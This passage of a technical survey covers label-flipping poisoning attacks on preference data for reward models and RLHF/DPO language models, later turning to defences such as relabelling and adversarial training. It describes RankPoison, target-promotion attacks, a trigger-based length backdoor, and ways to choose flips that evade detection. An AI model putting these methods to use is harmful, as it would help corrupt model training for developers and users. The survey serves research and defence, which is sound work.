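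The greedy guarantee is also of little use there. By the Welch bound, a dataset with many more than 768 vectors in 768 dimensions has a coherence of at least about 0.036. The condition above then covers at most 14 flips, even if all the vectors have the same length.

A real attacker would also choose the policy first and look for the flips afterwards. Flips in a small dataset can produce only a limited set of policies, and a policy chosen in advance will almost never be exactly one of them. The experiments don't measure how close an attacker could get to the chosen policy.

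Yang and colleagues also retrained the policy after some of the attacks. In one case with 50 pairs and seven flips, both methods found all seven, and the greedy one was about 5,000 times faster. The policy trained on the flipped labels was a distance of 0.224 from the one trained on clean labels. Yang and colleagues compare this with a distance of about 0.012 between policies trained on the recovered flips and on the planted ones. But the smaller distance hardly changed in lattice runs where $M$ was so large that the method missed many of the planted flips, which they attribute to the small training set. The 0.012 is therefore weak evidence that the attack reached its target.

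### Fewer flips with the same effect

Large preference datasets often have many more pairs than features, and Kusaka and colleagues study how an attacker can exploit this. Their method starts from an existing attack and looks for a cheaper one that produces the same reward model. It relies on the condition for a minimum of the reward-model loss. If $p_i$ is the share of labels on pair $i$ that favour the first answer, a linear reward with weights $w$ is optimal when

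$$\sum_i p_i d_i = \sum_i \sigma(w \cdot d_i)\, d_i.$$

The labels appear only in a sum on the left-hand side, so two sets of flips that produce the same sum lead to the same reward model.

An invented dataset has one feature, answer length. In 100 pairs the first answer is longer by 1 unit, and annotators preferred it in 62 of them. In another 100 pairs the first answer is longer by 3 units, and annotators preferred it in 82. The length differences in the pairs where the longer answer was preferred sum to 62 × 1 + 82 × 3 = 308, and the fitted weight on length is 0.50.

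An attacker wants the model to value length less. Flipping 30 labels on pairs with difference 1 lowers the sum by 30. So does flipping 10 labels on pairs with difference 3:

| Attack | Sum after the flips | Fitted weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 308 | 0.50 |
| 30 flips with difference 1 | 32 × 1 + 82 × 3 = 278 | 0.34 |
| 10 flips with difference 3 | 62 × 1 + 72 × 3 = 278 | 0.34 |

The two poisoned datasets look quite different, but training on them gives the same model. The clean model gives the longer answer a probability of 62% when the difference is 1 and 82% when it is 3, so the ten flips contradict clearer preferences. Like flips of an SVM's farthest points, they may be easier to notice.

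With several features, an exact substitute is rarely available in a single pair, but combinations also work. One flip with signed difference (1, 1) replaces two flips with (1, 0) and (0, 1). To find the best combination, let $a_i$ be 1 if the original attack flips pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $q_i$ be the share of the pair's labels that the new attack flips. The attacker solves

$$\min_q \sum_i q_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i q_i\, y_i d_i = \sum_i a_i\, y_i d_i, \qquad 0 \le q_i \le 1.$$

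This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The equation is essentially the one from the steering problem, but it is easier to solve because the attacker can flip a fraction of a pair's labels and because the original attack is always a solution. Finally, the method rounds each share to a value the annotators can produce, which is 0 or 1 if each pair has one annotator.

The equation has one line for each feature and one unknown for each pair. If there are no more pairs than features and the feature differences are independent, the original attack is the only solution and the program can't reduce the number of flips. The planted flips in the tests by Yang and colleagues were recoverable for the same reason. With 100,000 pairs and 4,000 features, there are at least 96,000 independent ways to change the flips without changing the result, and some of them need fewer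 flips. Each additional feature adds a line to the equation, and Kusaka and colleagues prove that richer features can't lower the minimum number of flips an equivalent attack needs, provided that they can still express everything the poorer ones could. An attacker who only wants longer answers and doesn't care what happens to the other features has more freedom in choosing flips.

On artificial data with random features, choosing the flips reduced the number needed once there were about five times as many pairs as features. The reduction grew faster with dataset size when the original flips were random than when they came from the *RLHFPoison* attack. This is plausible because random flips mostly cancel out, so a few chosen flips can reproduce their remaining effect.

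Kusaka and colleagues then took features from three language models and applied the program to two public preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 pairs) and HH-RLHF (160,800 pairs). The original attack, from *RLHFPoison*, flipped 5% of the labels to make the trained model write longer answers.

| Dataset | Model | Features | Pairs per feature | Flips saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 3,072 | 24 | 13.4% |
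| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7b | 4,096 | 18 | 10.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13b | 5,120 | 14 | 8.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 3,072 | 52 | 30.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7b | 4,096 | 39 | 29.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13b | 5,120 | 31 | 20.0% |

The program reduces the number of flips more when there are more pairs per feature, as the theory predicts. On a third dataset, which has fewer training pairs than features, it gave no reduction. The reductions are useful but not dramatic, since even in the best case the attack still flips about 3.5% of a very large dataset.

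Rounding may account for part of the reduction in flips. A linear program of this form has an optimal solution with at most as many partly flipped pairs as there are features. That limit is small compared with the dataset, but partial flips could still make up a large part of the new attack on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the original attack flipped about 3,700 labels and the models have between 3,072 and 5,120 features. Rounding a partial flip of less than one half down to zero lowers the flip count but also removes that flip's effect.

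### A chosen target and the largest error

Steering to a chosen model and maximising the error can take very different numbers of flips, as the length example shows.

The clean model prefers the longer answer in every pair and agrees with 72% of the labels. To maximise the model's disagreement with the honest labels, an attacker only has to make the weight on length negative. Flipping the labels of 36 pairs with difference 3 lowers the sum to 200, where the weight is zero. A 37th flip makes the weight negative, and agreement drops from 72% to 28%. To make the weight exactly −0.50, an attacker has to lower the sum by 216, which takes 72 flips. The last 35 flips don't change which answer the model prefers in any pair, but they make it more confident in its wrong preferences.

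That extra confidence can matter for a language model because DPO uses reward differences to set the probabilities of answers. A weight of −0.50 therefore favors shorter answers much more strongly than a weight just below zero, a difference that the number of wrong comparisons does not measure.

To use the steering method for maximum error, an attacker first has to choose a target model. Zhao and colleagues chose a model trained on reversed labels, but they needed to match only the direction of its weight vector, whereas the steering equation also fixes the vector's length. Reaching one exact target may be impossible, or wasteful when many other models would be just as bad.

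The constant shift still simplifies the search for maximum error. For a small number of flips, the trained parameters move by approximately

$$-H^{-1}\sum_{i \in F} v_i,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss at its minimum. In this approximation, the effects of flips add up in the parameters as well as in the gradient. An attacker who wants to lower the average margin on a set of honest comparisons could score every pair once and flip the labels at the top of the list. The approximation gets worse as flips accumulate. In the length example, the first 10 flips lower the weight by 0.17 and the next 10 by 0.14. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Kusaka and colleagues test an attack of this kind.

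Steering also becomes a different problem if the attacker can add pairs. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* assumes an attacker who can find two answers with any feature difference they like. The attacker then doesn't need to search over existing pairs, and the paper's attacks consist of copies of one specially designed pair. The upper bounds on the number of copies needed grow with the size of the clean dataset. These bounds show that so many copies are enough, not that they are necessary, although Yang and colleagues cite them as proof that an attacker needs a number of pairs proportional to the size of the original dataset. *Policy Teaching* also gives a lower bound for DPO, but it subtracts the size of the clean dataset, so it can be negative, and therefore uninformative, when that dataset is large.

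### When the features are trained too

If training also changes the features, the shift caused by a flip is no longer constant. Yang and colleagues note that an attacker can still compute all the vectors at the target parameters and solve the same equation there. If the equation has a solution, the gradient of the poisoned loss is zero at the target.

That no longer means training ends there. A neural network's loss can have many points with zero gradient, including some that aren't minima, and training that starts at the reference model may never come near the target. A small remaining gradient doesn't imply that the trained model is close to the target either, because that inference relied on the loss having a single minimum. Computing the vectors also takes more computation, since each pair requires a separate gradient calculation through the network. The paper reports no experiments with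 trained features.

Kusaka and colleagues take the theory further. They require only that the target reward be one of the possible minima of the loss, and they derive an upper and a lower limit on the number of flips. For the upper limit, the attacker solves the linear program with the features that the target model would have. For the lower limit, the equations reduce to one, in which the only feature of a pair is the gap between its two rewards under the target model. The attacker can solve that program simply by sorting the pairs by the size of this gap and flipping those with the largest gaps that push in the right direction, as in the exchange of 30 flips for 10. Kusaka and colleagues consider this lower limit too pessimistic for a defender to plan around.

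The argument for the upper limit has a gap. The linear program ensures that no change to the output layer alone would lower the loss on the new labels, but training can also change the features, and the proof doesn't rule out that other features would fit those labels better. For example, if a network is flexible enough to match the recorded share of votes on every pair separately, its best fit reproduces whatever the attacker recorded. Moving flips from some pairs to others then always changes the reward, so the program can't reach the same reward with fewer flips. The lower limit doesn't have this problem, because the single equation has to hold at any minimum that gives the target reward.

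Fixed features may still be a fair approximation when training changes a pretrained model only slightly. To test this, Kusaka and colleagues chose the flips using the features from before training, then trained all the layers with DPO for three passes through the data at a low learning rate. The table shows how much longer the resulting model's answers were, on average per prompt, than those of a model trained on the original labels.

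| Dataset | Model | Original attack | Attack with fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7b | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13b | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7b | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13b | 163% | 127% |

If the fixed-feature theory held exactly, the last two columns would match. They nearly do for two of the models on PKU-SafeRLHF. For the two Llama models on HH-RLHF, the original attack has standard errors of 36 and 55 percentage points, so the apparent losses could be noise. The other two differences are too large to be noise, since their standard errors are at most two points. Phi-3.5-mini lost half the effect on HH-RLHF, and Llama-2-13b wrote even longer answers on PKU-SafeRLHF after fewer flips. Rounding or changes in the features could explain either result.

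The experiment also doesn't compare the linear program's attack with the original attack at the same smaller budget. For instance, where the program used 30% fewer flips, the comparison would be an attack that simply leaves out 30% of the original flips. Without that comparison, the results show that a smaller attack can still lengthen the answers, but not how much of this effect is due to the linear program.

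## What have flipped preferences done to language models in experiments?

In 2023, *RLHFPoison* introduced RankPoison, an attack that flips preference labels to make a language model write longer answers. Kusaka and colleagues reduced the number of flips this attack needs. Companies usually charge for language models by the token, a word or part of a word, so longer answers cost customers more. The attacker also wants the model to stay about as safe as before, because a sudden rise in harmful answers would expose the attack.

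The main experiment used a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 330,000 entries, in which annotators had marked the less harmful of two answers. RankPoison chooses which labels to flip in three steps. First, it keeps only the pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter answer, since flipping the others would reward brevity. Second, it scores these pairs with a reward model trained on clean labels and keeps those whose two answers have nearly equal rewards, up to a quarter of the dataset. Third, it flips the labels of the remaining pairs with the largest differences in length, until it has flipped 5% of all labels.

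The researchers trained a reward model on the flipped labels, starting from the language model LLaMA-7B. They then trained the language model against that reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For comparison, they also ran the Random Flip attack, which chooses at random which labels to flip among the pairs that survive the first step. It is a tougher comparison than the random flips in the SVM experiments because all its flips already favour a longer answer.

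| | Clean labels | Random Flip | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Test pairs where the longer answer gets the higher reward | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Test pairs where the safer answer gets the higher reward | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

RankPoison made answers 36% longer and Random Flip made them 16% longer, so choosing carefully which labels to flip roughly doubled the effect. The last two rows show that Random Flip left the reward model's accuracy on safety unchanged, yet the final language model gave nearly twice as many harmful answers. RankPoison lowered that accuracy by a point but led to fewer harmful answers than Random Flip. A developer who checked only the reward model's accuracy would have missed the more harmful attack.

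RankPoison also works for goals other than longer answers. Flipping 5% of the labels to favor answers with more exclamation marks raised their frequency in the model's answers from 1.7% to 76%. RankPoison also lengthened answers more than Random Flip did with two other models, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B, and on the HH-RLHF dataset.

### Why RankPoison avoids confident pairs

The SVM attack alfa starts with the points that the classifier gets right by the largest margin, whereas RankPoison discards such pairs in its second step. The alfa attacker wants the classifier to fit the true labels badly, while the RankPoison attacker wants the reward model to keep fitting the safety labels but also favor longer responses.

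The attacker can use the size of the reward difference to measure how much a flip would conflict with the clean model. Under the logistic loss, flipping a pair's label changes the clean model's loss on that pair by exactly this difference, so flipping a pair with equal rewards leaves the loss unchanged.

The gradient also explains this for a linear reward with fixed features. Flipping a label shifts the gradient by the signed feature difference $yd$, so the next training step moves the weights by an extra amount proportional to $-yd$. The component of this movement along the current weights $w$ is proportional to $-y\,w \cdot d$, the negative of the margin. Flipping a confident pair therefore pushes the weights back against what the model has learned about safety, while flipping a pair with equal rewards moves them perpendicular to $w$.

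In an invented example, answers have two features, safety and length, and the clean weights are (2, 0). In one pair, the preferred answer is safer by 1 and shorter by 1, so $yd = (1, -1)$ and the margin is 2. In another, the answers are equally safe and the preferred one is shorter by 3, so $yd = (0, -3)$ and the margin is 0. With a step size of 0.1, flipping the first label moves the weights by an extra (−0.1, 0.1), and flipping the second by an extra (0, 0.3). The second flip adds three times as much weight to length as the first and takes none away from safety.

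The filter also limits how much longer the answers get. Without it, answers averaged 116 tokens, 84% longer than the clean model's, but 16.7% of them were harmful and the reward model's accuracy on safety fell to 65.8%. The extra length may not come from the confident pairs themselves, because dropping the filter also lets the attack pick the pairs with the largest length differences in the whole dataset.

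Flipping the labels of near-equal pairs also makes the attack harder to detect, though the experiment didn't measure this. Honest annotators disagree about these pairs most often, so a flipped label looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. The SVM attacks don't account for the risk of detection.

### Promoting a single answer

An attacker may want to change how a model rates one answer rather than its general behavior. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied attackers who want a reward model to rate a chosen target above the alternatives (promotion) or below them (demotion). For promotion, the success rate is the share of alternatives that the reward model rates below the target. The researchers usually chose the hardest targets, promoting the answer that a clean reward model rated lowest and demoting the one it rated highest.

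Their simplest attacks only rank the pairs by their distance from a target. The attacker flips the labels of the pairs whose losing answers are closest to the target to promote it, or those whose winning answers are closest to demote it. The distance can be between the answers' raw features, between their features inside a trained reward model, or between the rewards that a clean model gives them.

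The best of these rules succeeded 100% of the time at both promotion and demotion after flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, in a PKU-SafeRLHF dataset of 30,000 pairs. The overall accuracy of the reward model, which was built from LLaMA-7B, hardly changed.

The dataset made this easy. As Wu and colleagues explain, it compares a fairly small set of prompts and answers, so many answers are identical or nearly identical. An attacker can find and flip the comparisons that involve the target or its near-copies, and those few labels may be most of the evidence about the target. The attack that made a classifier label trucks as cars worked the same way, with few flips overall but many within the class. The 0.3% figure depends on how often this dataset repeats its answers, so it doesn't describe preference data in general. It also comes from a single run, because training the models was expensive.

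The attack still worked after a language model was trained. The model trained on clean labels gave a randomly chosen target answer less than 1% of the time. Flipping 1% of the labels raised the success rate to 93%, and flipping 5% raised it to 99%. These were easier targets than the lowest-rated answer, so the figures don't show precisely how much of the effect was lost between the reward model and the language model. The main experiments also compare the attacks only with one another, not with random flips.

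### Ranking rules against gradients

Wu and colleagues also built a gradient-based attack that resembles alfa-cr. The attack estimates the effect of retraining using the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, as in the small-flip approximation for linear rewards. It is therefore close to the one-pass scoring attack that the theoretical papers did not test.

They also compared the two kinds of attack on preference data from simulated robots (in a program called MuJoCo), Atari games and Amazon reviews, in addition to safety comparisons. In the robot and game data, the reward model learns which of two sequences of actions went better. They converted the reviews' star ratings into comparisons. The table gives the results for promotion.

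| Data | Reward model | More effective attack | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots | Neural network | Gradient, though close at 1–5% of labels | About 90% on one robot and just over 50% on two others, with 10% flipped |
| Atari games | Neural network | About equal | Nearly 50%, with 5% flipped |
| Amazon reviews | Neural network | Ranking | 100%, with 5% flipped |
| Amazon reviews | Linear | Gradient, by a little | 100%, with 10% flipped |
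| Safety comparisons | LLaMA-7B | Only ranking tested | 100%, with 0.3% flipped |

Simple rules often match the gradient attack, and on the Amazon data with a neural network they clearly beat it. Flipping the points farthest from the boundary also worked well against linear SVMs. But distance from the boundary doesn't measure a point's relevance to a particular target, so this rule suits an attacker who wants general damage. The rules for preference data instead rank pairs by their similarity to the answer the attacker cares about.

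The gradient attack's main weakness is the amount of computation it needs. The matrix of second derivatives has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is unmanageable for large networks. With a standard method that avoids building the matrix, one attack took about 12 hours on Atari and another took about five on the Amazon data. Compressing the inputs to 20 numbers made the attack faster but lost detail in the data. Wu and colleagues didn't try the gradient attack on LLaMA-7B, so their results show that ranking can succeed on language models but not whether it is the better method for them.

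The attack needed twice as many flips to always succeed against the linear reward model as against the neural network. This fits the finding that flips sometimes damaged RBF support vector machines more than linear ones. A flexible model can raise the reward of one answer without changing most others, but a linear model has to change a weight that all answers share, so many honest labels counteract the change. This is consistent with Kusaka and colleagues' proof that richer features never make an equivalent attack easier, because the proof concerns an attacker who wants to reproduce an entire reward function, while promotion only requires one answer to rank highest.

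### Flips chosen with the wrong model

An attacker rarely knows which network the developer will train. On the robot data, Wu and colleagues computed flips using a different network from the one under attack, and these worked about as well as flips computed using the attacked network itself. Success fell fairly slowly as the attacker could see and change less of the dataset. In Zhao and colleagues' spam experiments, flips computed for linear classifiers transferred about as well, but flips computed for RBF machines did not.

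One version of the gradient attack, which trained a network on the clean labels and then computed the flips from it, failed almost completely on the robot data. Averaging over several networks with random starting weights worked much better. FLIP, the label-only backdoor for images, needed a trained network because it depends on learned features. The robot data have few input features and probably don't require that kind of learning. On the Amazon data with a linear reward model, where the starting weights matter less, the version with prior training worked better.

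There is less evidence about transfer between language models. In one RankPoison experiment, BeaverDam-7B, a model that detects harmful answers, replaced the clean reward model in the filter. The attack worked slightly better: answers averaged 91 tokens and 8.3% were harmful. BeaverDam-7B also counted the harmful answers in the evaluation, which may have inflated the 8.3% figure. Still, the experiment shows that an attacker doesn't need a reward model trained on the developer's clean data. Ranking by raw features requires no trained reward model.

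### From a small bias to a large change in behaviour

Unlike a classifier's predictions, a reward model's predictions are used in a second optimisation, which searches for the answers the reward model scores highest. At the optimum, the probability of each answer is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$.

Suppose flipped labels raise the reward of answer $a$ by δ and leave the reward of $a'$ unchanged. The odds of $a$ against $a'$ then grow by a factor of $e^{\delta}$ in the reward model's prediction of what annotators prefer, and by a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$ in the language model. Developers often set β well below 1. Kusaka and colleagues used 0.1 for their DPO runs, which makes the exponent for the language model ten times the exponent for the reward model.

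If two answers have equal rewards and the language model gives them equally often, a bias of 0.2 toward one moves the reward model's prediction that it is preferred from 50% to 55%. That change would be hard to detect in a test of the reward model's accuracy. With β at 0.1, the language model's chance of giving that answer rather than the other rises from 50% to 88%. The promotion results fit this pattern. Raising the chance of a target answer from 1% to 93% multiplies its odds by about 1,300, which requires a bias of 7.2β. At the same β, that is a bias of 0.72, which would move the reward model's prediction for an even comparison from 50% to only 67%.

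The same calculation works for a general habit such as length. Suppose that the lengths of a model's possible answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and that flips add a bias of $b$ to the reward for every token. Multiplying the distribution by $e^{bL/\beta}$, where $L$ is the length, gives another normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean of

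$$m + \frac{b s^2}{\beta}.$$

RankPoison lengthened the average answer by 22.5 tokens, from a mean of 63. Invented but simple values give the same increase: a standard deviation of 30 tokens, β = 0.1 and a bias toward length of 0.0025 per token. For two answers that differ by 30 tokens, that bias amounts to 0.075 and moves an even comparison to 51.9% in favor of the longer one. A preference for length that barely affects any single comparison can thus lengthen the average answer by more than a third, because the policy applies it to every answer it could give.

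The amplification is the same in DPO because its optimal policy has the same form. In both cases the formula describes training run to convergence, but real runs usually stop earlier. *RLHFPoison* reports that running PPO for longer made the language model more vulnerable, without any need to train the reward model for longer.

### When reward accuracy misleads

The formula depends on the size of a reward difference, while accuracy records only which answer has the higher reward, so their results can differ. A second RankPoison experiment, which shows how much they can differ, flipped labels only for questions that begin with "How". The aim was to make the model write longer answers to those questions and behave normally elsewhere. Because this trigger already occurs in the data, the attacker doesn't have to edit any prompts, as they would to insert a strange code word.

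| | "How": clean | "How": RankPoison | Other: clean | Other: RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer gets the higher reward | 32.9% | 64.8% | 43.6% | 44.3% |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 65.3 | 80.8 | 62.3 | 71.1 |
| Safer answer gets the higher reward | 71.0% | 60.2% | 69.7% | 70.1% |
| Harmful answers | 1.9% | 2.6% | 8.5% | 14.3% |

The reward model favoured longer answers far more often for "How" questions, which were the trigger, and hardly changed on other questions. The language model, however, also gave 14% longer answers to the other questions. On safety, changes in the reward model's accuracy didn't match changes in the language model's harmful answers. For "How" questions, the reward model lost 11 points of accuracy, but harmful answers rose by less than one point. For other questions, the reward model's accuracy improved slightly, but harmful answers rose by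 two thirds.

For "How" questions, Random Flip raised the share of pairs in which the longer answer got the higher reward from 33% to 59%, but the language model's answers grew by only two tokens. The bias toward longer answers may have been consistent in direction but too small to affect the language model much in a short run of PPO.

Two other differences could explain the rest. The accuracy test uses answers from the dataset, whereas PPO trains on answers that the language model writes itself, and a reward model can be reliable on one set but not the other. The language model also uses the same weights for all questions, so a habit it learns on some can spread to others. Chance variation between PPO runs may also be large, because Random Flip more than doubled harmful answers to questions whose labels it had not touched. Clean accuracy and the trigger's success rate together describe a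 backdoor in an image classifier fairly well, but a reward model needs a third measurement, taken on the language model after training.

### Flips confined to one topic

Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, consider a different attacker, the maker of the software that trains the model. Developers often use ready-made tools for preference training, and one open-source library, TRL, had more than 8 million downloads. A dishonest maker could build a tool that searches the developer's data for examples on a topic, flips their labels and then trains as usual. This attacker fits the standard threat model better than an annotator does, because the developer gives the tool the whole dataset.

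In the experiment, a developer wants to reduce hate speech. The data were 6,192 pairs from HH-RLHF, and a classifier identified hate speech in a quarter of them. The attack flipped between 25% and 100% of the hate-speech pairs, chosen at random. The researchers used two small reward models, DistilBERT and the smallest GPT-2, and measured their accuracy on HH-RLHF's test set.

| Share of the topic's labels flipped | Share of all labels | DistilBERT | GPT-2 |
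|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 6% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 19% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 25% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

Reversing every label on the topic lowered the GPT-2 reward model's accuracy by about three points. Testing over all topics makes the damage look smaller than it is on the targeted topic, just as overall accuracy did for the attack on trucks.

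Entezami and Naseh then used PPO to train three sizes of GPT-2, with 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and scored their answers with the clean reward model. Models trained against attacked reward models generally scored lower, most clearly when the attack had flipped every label on the topic. They report a significant change even at the lowest attack level, where 6% of all labels were wrong. The largest model's scores instead gathered near zero when it was trained against the fully attacked DistilBERT, which Entezami and Naseh interpret as a sign of lower-quality answers. They conclude that nobody can predict the exact effect without studying the dataset closely.

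The evidence has several weaknesses. A reward model that agrees with human labels only two thirds of the time scored the answers, and no people read them. The paper shows the language models' results as graphs of score distributions but gives no number for the size of the shift. It also notes that attacked reward models give higher rewards than the clean one to a test set rich in hate speech. This is weak evidence of an attack, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the preference loss unchanged, so two reward models can differ in their overall level of reward for no meaningful reason.

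The main text doesn't compare concentrated flips with flips spread over all topics either, so the experiment can't separate the effect of concentration from the effect of having 6% to 25% wrong labels. In the invented dataset with ten types of comparison, the whole effect came from concentrating the flips.

### Where the effect faded

RankPoison outperformed Random Flip at flip rates of 3%, 5%, 10% and 20%, but not at 1%. Yet Wu and colleagues promoted one particular answer with 93% success at a flip rate of 1%. The difference is probably that RankPoison's goal, making answers longer, is much broader. Nearly every pair contains a longer and a shorter answer, so almost all the honest labels carry some information about length and counteract the flips, while few of them concern any one particular answer.

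The effect also depends on whether the preference data are used to train the language model directly. *Best-of-Venom*, which injects new pairs instead of flipping labels, describes a common practice: developers first train the language model to imitate the preferred answers, then train a reward model on the same pairs. Bad data can therefore affect the language model twice, and training the two models on separate data weakened the attack. Sharing the data would also strengthen a label-flipping attack, because a flip turns a rejected answer into a preferred one for the language model to imitate. RankPoison could affect the language model only through the reward model, because the language model had learned to follow instructions from a different dataset.

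*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no preference labels to flip. GRPO generates several answers to a prompt, scores them by a fixed rule, and favours the better ones. But it needs tasks with answers that a rule can check, and length, tone and harmfulness mostly don't qualify. Developers who use GRPO for mathematics may still rely on preferences for everything else.

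Larger language models don't always resist poisoned preferences better than smaller ones, as Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found in *PoisonBench*. They also found that the effect of an attack has a log-linear relationship with the poisoned share of the data. Their attacks use triggers, so the results are evidence about preference poisoning in general and only indirectly about flips. Kusaka and colleagues, who tested flips on DPO, also found no consistent benefit from size. Under the original RankPoison attack, their largest model had the biggest average increase in answer length on HH-RLHF and the smallest on PKU-SafeRLHF.

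### Models, attackers and real systems

The largest language models in the flip experiments have 13 billion parameters, and the platform study used models below 1 billion. The October 2026 experiments by Yang and colleagues use log-linear policies and some small nonlinear ones. Commercial developers train much larger models on preference data that outsiders can't inspect, and they add other stages of training before and after preference training. The experiments can't be used to calculate how flipping 5% of the labels would affect those models.

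The experiments also assume that the attacker knows a great deal. RankPoison searches the entire dataset for the best pairs, which *RLHFPoison* describes as a worst case. The tests that gave the attacker only part of the data used robots and Atari games, not language. Wu and colleagues argue that access is easier to get than it sounds, because only 70 annotators produced the roughly 330,000 entries in PKU-SafeRLHF. Four dishonest annotators could corrupt nearly 6% of the dataset.

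If the work is evenly divided, four annotators out of 70 label 5.7% of the pairs. That is more than the 5% flipped in RankPoison, but the annotators can only flip pairs they are given. To flip 5% of the dataset, they would have to reverse seven of every eight labels they gave, which leaves almost no room to pick near-equal pairs with large differences in length. Flipping many of their pairs also wouldn't help them, because the longer answer had already won. Promoting a target looks easier because it takes 0.3% of the labels, or about one in 19 of theirs, but other people would label most of the comparisons that involve the target. The annotators' attack would be closer to Random Flip than to RankPoison. Random Flip still made answers 16% longer, though it could draw on the whole dataset.

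The researchers ran all of these attacks on models they had trained for the purpose. None of the studies documents flipped preference labels in a deployed system, and Wu and colleagues call the practical exploitation of poisoning attacks an open research question. They also tried several existing defences against their own flips, and none worked consistently.

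## Can flipped labels be found and removed?

Sanitization means finding suspicious training labels and removing or correcting them before or during training. It works well when similar examples nearly always have the same honest label, because a flipped label then stands out. Researchers developed most existing methods for classifiers, where this is often true, but it is much less true of preferences.

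### Spreading the influence

The oldest defence doesn't look for flips. It tries to limit the harm that any one label can do. Training an SVM on labels $z$ amounts to choosing the influences $\alpha_i$ that minimise

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i,j} \alpha_i\alpha_j\, z_i z_j K(x_i,x_j) - \sum_i \alpha_i,$$

subject to the cap $C$ and a balance condition between the classes. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* proposed a correction to the kernel matrix in this formula. According to *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, the correction replaces each product $z_i z_j K(x_i,x_j)$ by its expected value, on the assumption that all labels flip independently and with the same probability η.

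The product of two different examples' labels keeps its sign if both labels flip or neither does, so its average is $(1-2\eta)^2$ times the original. The product of an example's label with itself is always 1. At η = 0.2, the correction therefore multiplies all the entries for different examples by 0.36 and leaves the terms with $\alpha_i^2$ unchanged. Those squared terms penalize giving one example a large influence, and they now count for more relative to the others, so training spreads the influence over more examples.

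*Infinity-norm support vector machines against adversarial label contamination* starts from a similar weakness. An SVM bases its decisions on a subset of the training examples, the support vectors, which is risky if an attacker can change their labels. The infinity norm of a list of numbers is its largest absolute value. A penalty on this norm depends only on that largest value, so the smaller ones can grow to the same size without increasing the penalty, and the values tend to even out. Protecting the current support vectors isn't enough, however, because in the eight-point example the most harmful flips were to points that had no influence before the attack.

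### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* describes a method that looks for flipped labels. For each training example, the method finds the $k$ nearest neighbours and their most common label. If the share of neighbours with that label reaches a threshold, the method assigns it to the example. Otherwise the example keeps its own label. The defender can repeat this until no label changes. The method relies on harmful flips lying far from the decision boundary, among unflipped examples of their true class.

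Suppose a spam campaign consists of four nearly identical emails, far from all other mail, and the defender uses three neighbours and a threshold of one half. Each email's neighbours are then the other three. The correct label for all four is "spam".

| Flips among the four | Effect of relabelling | Wrong labels afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corrects the flip | 0 |
| 2 | Corrects both flips but changes both honest labels | 2 |
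| 3 | Keeps all three flips and changes the honest label | 4 |

An isolated flip has three correctly labelled neighbours, so relabelling corrects it. With three flips, each flipped email has two flipped neighbours and keeps its wrong label. The one correctly labelled email has three flipped neighbours, so relabelling flips it too, leaving all four mislabelled. With two flips, repeating the procedure would swap the labels back and forth forever.

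A larger neighbourhood can help. If the next four nearest emails are correctly labelled spam, a rule that uses seven neighbours corrects all three flips. But close to the boundary between classes, a larger neighbourhood also includes more examples of the other class.

The paper tested the method on linear classifiers, with 100 training examples from each of three datasets. Its greedy attack changed 20% of the labels and multiplied the error by 2.8 on breast cancer data, 6.0 on handwritten digits and 4.5 on spam. After relabelling, the error was close to its level before the attack on the cancer and spam data and slightly higher on the digits. Relabelling also raised the error a little when there was no attack.

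These results depend on trusted data. The defender chose $k$ using 100 validation examples that the attacker couldn't change, and the training set also had 100 examples. A defender with that many clean labels could have trained on them directly. The requirement is more reasonable for a large training set, where a few hundred checked labels are a small fraction of the total.

### Training against simulated flips

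*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* introduced FLORAL, which trains an SVM while attacking its labels. Each round, it finds the examples with the most influence on the decision boundary, flips the labels of a random half of them, and takes one training step on the result. It then uses the updated influences to choose new flips. Because the most influential labels keep changing, the boundary can't come to depend on a few of them.

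The paper compared FLORAL with the older defences on two datasets. Moon is an artificial set of 2,000 points in two dimensions, where the attack flipped the labels of points far from a linear boundary. The other is a set of 50,000 film reviews, each of which the language model RoBERTa turned into 768 features. There, the attack flipped the labels of the reviews with the most influence on RoBERTa. The table gives the accuracy on clean test labels at the end of training.

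| Data | Labels flipped | Ordinary SVM | Kernel correction | Nearest neighbours | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 0% | 96.8% | 94.0% | 88.1% | 96.6% |
| Moon | 10% | 90.0% | 86.8% | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| Moon | 20% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 77.1% | 86.5% |
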